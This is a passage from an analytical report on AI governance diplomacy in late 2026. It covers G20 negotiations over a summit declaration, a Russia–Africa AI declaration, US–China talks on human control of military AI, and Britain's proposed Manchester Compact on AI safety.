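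Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Governments had written a great deal, and Agafonov's own government had endorsed some of it. Oddly, he does not mention the Carolina Principles in any of the three reports, though they were the obvious thing for a G20 sherpa to bring up when journalists asked about the G20 and AI. Perhaps he did and nobody printed it. Otherwise, the omission suggests that he was answering without preparation, which would fit how closely his words followed his earlier comments on economics.

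Agafonov's remarks can be read more charitably if "regulation" means binding rules that apply across borders, because much less of that existed. Neither the Carolina Principles nor the 2019 principles bind anyone. Someone drafting an international agreement could borrow terms from these texts, but they set no thresholds or penalties and provide for no inspectors.

Agafonov may not have been talking about international rules when he spoke of a blank sheet. In RIA Novosti's account, the phrase comes right after his comment that Russia's new AI law would need further regulations. Those had not been written by 2 October, so the phrase described Russian law fairly accurately. Kommersant, however, connects the lack of fixed points with the question about a G20 agreement.

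On any of these readings, Agafonov said that something *has to* be written on the sheet, so he was not arguing against regulation. This fits with Lavrov's earlier statement, reported by the regional news site 72news.ru, that he was ready for international rules on AI.

### Can law keep up?

Agafonov's other doubt was about speed, and the evidence supports him. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer from one G20 summit to the next. If leaders wrote a capability limit into a declaration one December, it could be out of date before they met again. Even the EU, which already had an AI law, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

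But this argument applies only to rules that depend on a detailed description of the technology. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei requested at the Security Council, would mean the same thing for next year's models as for this year's. So would a duty to report serious incidents. California has already used ordinary legal tools like these without crippling the technology. It has public reporting provisions that cover four categories of risk, and it has worked with New York on a common definition of an AI incident.

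The UN panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. If the panel is right, the speed of AI development is a reason to start with the few rules likely to last and leave the details to a body that can revise them more than once a year. The G20 could ask for such a body, as it did with bank capital, but its sherpas could not do that body's work in a two-day meeting on a summit declaration.

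## The draft declaration and other AI talks from October to December 2026

The sherpas left Washington on 2 October with ten weeks to finish the Doral declaration. Russian officials commented on its progress several times after that, but talked far more about trade and economics than about AI. Meanwhile, Russia adopted a declaration on AI with African states, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Britain promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027.

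### Foreign ministers in Atlanta

G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October and did not agree on a joint text. The United States issued a chair's statement instead.

Diplomats told the Associated Press that this had long been the plan, according to a Spanish version of its report published by América TeVé. Members were too divided over Russia's war in Ukraine, the American and Israeli war against Iran, US tariffs and China's actions in the South China Sea. Russia also opposed membership for Poland, and other governments objected to the exclusion of South Africa. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled the group photograph after European diplomats threatened to boycott it over the presence of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the lack of consensus did not surprise him, since countries that were fighting wars were taking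 part.

AI seems to have played little part. A long summary of the chair's statement by the Turkish broadcaster A News covers shipping routes, energy, fertilisers, critical minerals, food and Ebola. It mentions digital technology as a reason for growing energy demand, but doesn't mention rules for AI. On energy, the US presidency wrote that "every country is entitled to make its own sovereign choices", much as ministers had said about technology in the Carolina Principles.

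The Miami summit could still succeed despite the failure in Atlanta. Foreign ministers deal with wars, while the leaders' declaration is mostly about economics, and ministers from nearly the same countries had agreed on a technology text in September. The diplomats in Atlanta also said that everyone wanted the summit to succeed. But if leaders settled for a chair's statement in December, any paragraph on AI would be purely American.

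### The state of the draft

Agafonov said in October that the Americans were preparing a short but substantive document, according to Vzglyad. In early November, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Pankin told TASS that intensive negotiations on the text were under way. He liked its focus on the main economic problems but said some parts needed a lot of work, KP.RU reported. Russia was coordinating its positions with its BRICS partners and other emerging economies. Pankin also hoped the summit would help the largest economies return to cooperating as equals, according to Life.ru.

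The draft was at an advanced stage by 4 December, according to Marat Berdyev, the Russian Foreign Ministry's ambassador for G20 affairs. He told the newspaper Izvestia that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade, and that Russia was proposing specific solutions, RIA Novosti reported.

On the trade dispute, Oskolkova (2026) wrote for the Russian news agency Novy Den that the United States wants the G20 to support a revision of world trade rules that would legitimise its import duties. The main obstacle is the World Trade Organization's most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a member to offer all other members the same terms, while Trump's tariffs differ from country to country. The US Supreme Court struck down his first set in February 2026, and in the summer he imposed new duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries. Anton Bespalov of the Valdai Club, a Russian think tank,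 doubted that Washington would succeed, because other members did not support it and about 80% of world trade still follows the most-favoured-nation rule.

The dispute could also block the AI passage, since G20 negotiators treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed. A vague sentence on trade would be the easy solution, but the host would have to accept it. The sherpas planned their last round for 11 and 12 December, ending two days before the summit, with Agafonov leading the Russian team.

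### What is known about the AI passage

Nobody appears to have published the draft's wording on AI by 6 December. Pankin and Berdyev did not mention AI in the reported parts of their interviews, which suggests it was not among the main disputes, although Berdyev named trade only as an example.

The best clue to what the draft declaration says about AI is the plan for leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles, described in Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Every invited member had already endorsed them, so a sentence adopting them would be easy to agree on and would fit a short declaration. Common rules for AI would need a much longer passage, and no report suggests that anyone tried to add one.

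Leaders are also unlikely to discuss AI at length in Miami. The organisers had not planned a separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate, according to Politico, as cited in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI").

The host did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank either, although they normally attend. HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, reported that Washington wanted a simpler agenda and thought international organisations should stick to their core tasks. A presidency with that view would probably not ask an international organisation to write rules for AI.

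### Russia's delegation

Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation in Miami. Trump said on 16 October that he would like to see Vladimir Putin there, but on 4 December he said he did not expect him and that Russia would send someone senior, according to Vedomosti. Russian business people also planned to attend some events around the summit that have no official G20 status, including a discussion among sovereign wealth funds.

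Putin's absence should make little difference to the AI passage, because Agafonov and the other sherpas are supposed to finish the text before the leaders arrive. In his place, Russia's main speaker will be the minister who told the UN in September that universal AI rules required every country's participation.

### The Russia–Africa declaration of 29 October

Russia had more influence over a declaration on cooperation in the civilian use of AI, which it issued with African states at their third summit, in Moscow on 28 and 29 October. Delegations from 48 of Africa's 54 countries attended, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site. Putin co-chaired the summit with President Évariste Ndayishimiye of Burundi, the chair of the African Union.

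The Kremlin published the declaration on its website. RIA Novosti quoted the passages on standards and local law in separate reports. The business news agency Prime quoted the passages on labels, national AI capabilities and access to resources. As in G20 texts, the declaration's verbs show how firmly governments committed themselves.

| Subject | Verb | What the governments want |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | "support" | Compatible, non-discriminatory approaches to standards, testing methods and risk management, and fair access to markets |
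| Resources | "advocate" | Equal access for every state to training data, computing power, software and hardware |
| Labels | "stress the importance of" | Universal rules for labelling and watermarking AI-generated content |
| National capabilities | "welcome" | Cooperation that reduces inequality and helps countries build "sovereign" AI |
| Local law | "note the importance of" | Developers and suppliers obeying the law wherever people use their AI |

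The passage on local law has the weakest verb, and its point is mainly political, since companies already have to obey the laws of the countries where they operate. Most of the leading developers are American, and the signatories were saying that these companies should adapt to local rules, particularly on intellectual property, data protection, consumer protection and information security. This would suit a government like Russia's, which plans to check some models for compliance with "traditional values".

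Equal access to resources is the most ambitious demand and would be the hardest to get through the G20. It would imply that countries should not withhold advanced chips from one another. The United States withholds them from China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that he saw no reason to relax the restrictions. The Carolina Principles contain no such demand. Russia could get African governments to agree to this language, as it got BRICS to do in 2025, because few African governments control these resources.

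Universal labelling rules might have to go further than Russia's AI law, which leaves labelling to users. The declaration also supports work on open-source AI, which many Russian developers depend on.

According to Life.ru, most provisions in the summit's documents only set directions for future work, and the governments gave no dates for the technology projects.

The declaration could still matter for the G20, because Russia and the African Union both have seats there and now have shared wording on AI. There is no sign that either offered it for the Doral draft. In the summit's main declaration, a separate document with 101 points, the leaders called for South Africa's quick return to full participation in the G20, the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reported.

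### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The United States and China were discussing more practical measures with each other than anyone had proposed to the G20. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng talked about an emergency channel through which each country could notify the other of a serious AI incident, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

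Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi met there around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18 and 19 November. The public accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
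- China's account, also quoted by Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

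Bessent's version is the most specific, but VOA later reported that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The three accounts are compatible, and the Chinese and American versions overlap most clearly on human control. Whether the incident channel starts working would be a better test of cooperation than a shared phrase, but the accounts don't show whether it will.

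Four days before the meeting, the State Department announced a US-led agreement to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion. The nine partners included five other G20 countries: Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. Asked about the agreement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit everyone and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. The United States and China were trying to cooperate on accidents while competing over chips and minerals. This may work between two countries, but it limits what they would accept in a G20 text, because a promise of equal access would bear on that competition.

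### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain, which was next to hold the G20 presidency, had the most ambitious plan for AI in the group. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, like his foreign secretary, promised in September to seek common AI standards through the G20, the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena reported in *Andy Burnhamas*. He gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

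Burnham wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute warned that AI systems' abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was still "highly uncertain" about this. It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. The institute wrote that this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

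*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four "guardrails" the compact would have. Parts of them resemble the G20's 2019 AI principles.

| British guardrail | Closest idea in the 2019 principles | What Britain would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Safeguards such as room for a human to decide | A focus on AI that helps to build AI |
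| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Information for governments and the public about dangers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Records that let others check what a system did | Outside checks on the developer, as well as on the system |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Benefits for people and the planet | An explicit aim of preventing misuse |

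The second and third guardrails would change the most. They would require companies to disclose what they know and to let outsiders examine their work, whereas the Carolina Principles mainly advise governments on how to avoid unnecessary rules. But the guardrails are only headings so far. Britain has not said which companies they would cover, what would count as an incident or what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection.

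The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent tests of their models. Britain therefore has a body that can draft a text, which Agafonov did not have in October. This is still very different from the bank capital rules, because the institute belongs to one government and nobody else has to use what it writes.

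Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had called for such a law in September. One argument for waiting is that developers work in many countries, and a common standard would spare them conflicting rules. But other governments could then delay British legislation by failing to agree, and Britain would be asking them to accept safeguards it had not yet put into law itself.

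### Doubts about the plan

The plan's most obvious weakness is its timing. Burnham told the committee that the world could not wait until the summit in November 2027 to act, yet he wants the G20 to reach agreement at that summit. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that he expected only something very general in Miami, such as a speech. Sherpas usually outline a summit agreement at their first meetings, in December or January and then in March. British officials therefore planned to promote the four ideas in private conversations in Miami and leave the detailed work for 2027.

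People in British politics also doubted that the ideas were ready. Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before his appearance, according to Politico's sources. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed much more work. An MP from Burnham's own Labour Party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham's allies replied that he had thought hard about AI and cared about it.

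Washington may not want any of it. In September it opposed new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Existing institutes and private auditors could carry out independent checks without a new body. But a compact that made such checks compulsory would go well beyond what the United States had just persuaded everyone to endorse.

Some British officials would address this in two steps. They would start with technical standards, many of which companies and others are already developing, and let AI companies largely police themselves. A formal global agreement would come later, and they expected the United States, China or both to resist it. The first step looks achievable, although Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, thought fully developed standards would take years. It would also leave most enforcement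 to the companies whose behaviour worries Burnham.

The other possibility is a smaller group. The government has talked of a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could act without waiting for the slowest member, but it would lose the G20's main advantage, which is having both the United States and China as members. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both countries.

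Companies may be easier to persuade than governments. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under the principles, developers and the organisations that use their systems would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The backers did not intend the principles as a basis for regulation, so a company's support for them is little evidence that the company would accept outside inspectors.

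Human control is the part of the compact most likely to survive. Burnham calls it the core principle, China used nearly the same words after Shenzhen, and Bessent accepted it for military decisions. Russia supports it too, as long as each state decides for itself how to ensure it. G20 members could probably agree on a sentence saying humans must remain in control of AI, but they would find it much harder to agree on who checks compliance.

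### Russia and the British presidency

Russia intends to take part in Britain's G20 meetings. At his October press conference in Washington, Agafonov said it was too early to discuss whether Britain might try to restrict Russia's role, but he called any such attempt short-sighted. According to Vesti, he said a summit without all the members would undermine the G20's legitimacy and prevent it from deciding by consensus. He added that Britain had already named some priorities and that these deserved broad discussion that included Russia. Vesti did not list them, but British ministers had been publicly promoting AI as a priority for more than a week.

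His point about legitimacy is reasonable and consistent with his objection to South Africa's exclusion. His point about consensus is weaker, because the G20 adopted texts without South Africa throughout 2026, and Russia itself joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles. If members could call that a consensus, they could do the same without Russia in Manchester.

Losing Russia would also matter less to an AI agreement than losing the United States or China, because Russia has so little computing power. Leaving it out would remove one likely objection to common rules. But Agafonov had said that the BRICS countries were united against South Africa's exclusion, and they might also object if Britain shut out Russia. Burnham cannot get the agreement he wants without China, a BRICS member, so Britain has a practical reason to invite Russia, even though European ministers would not pose for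 a photograph with Lavrov in Atlanta.
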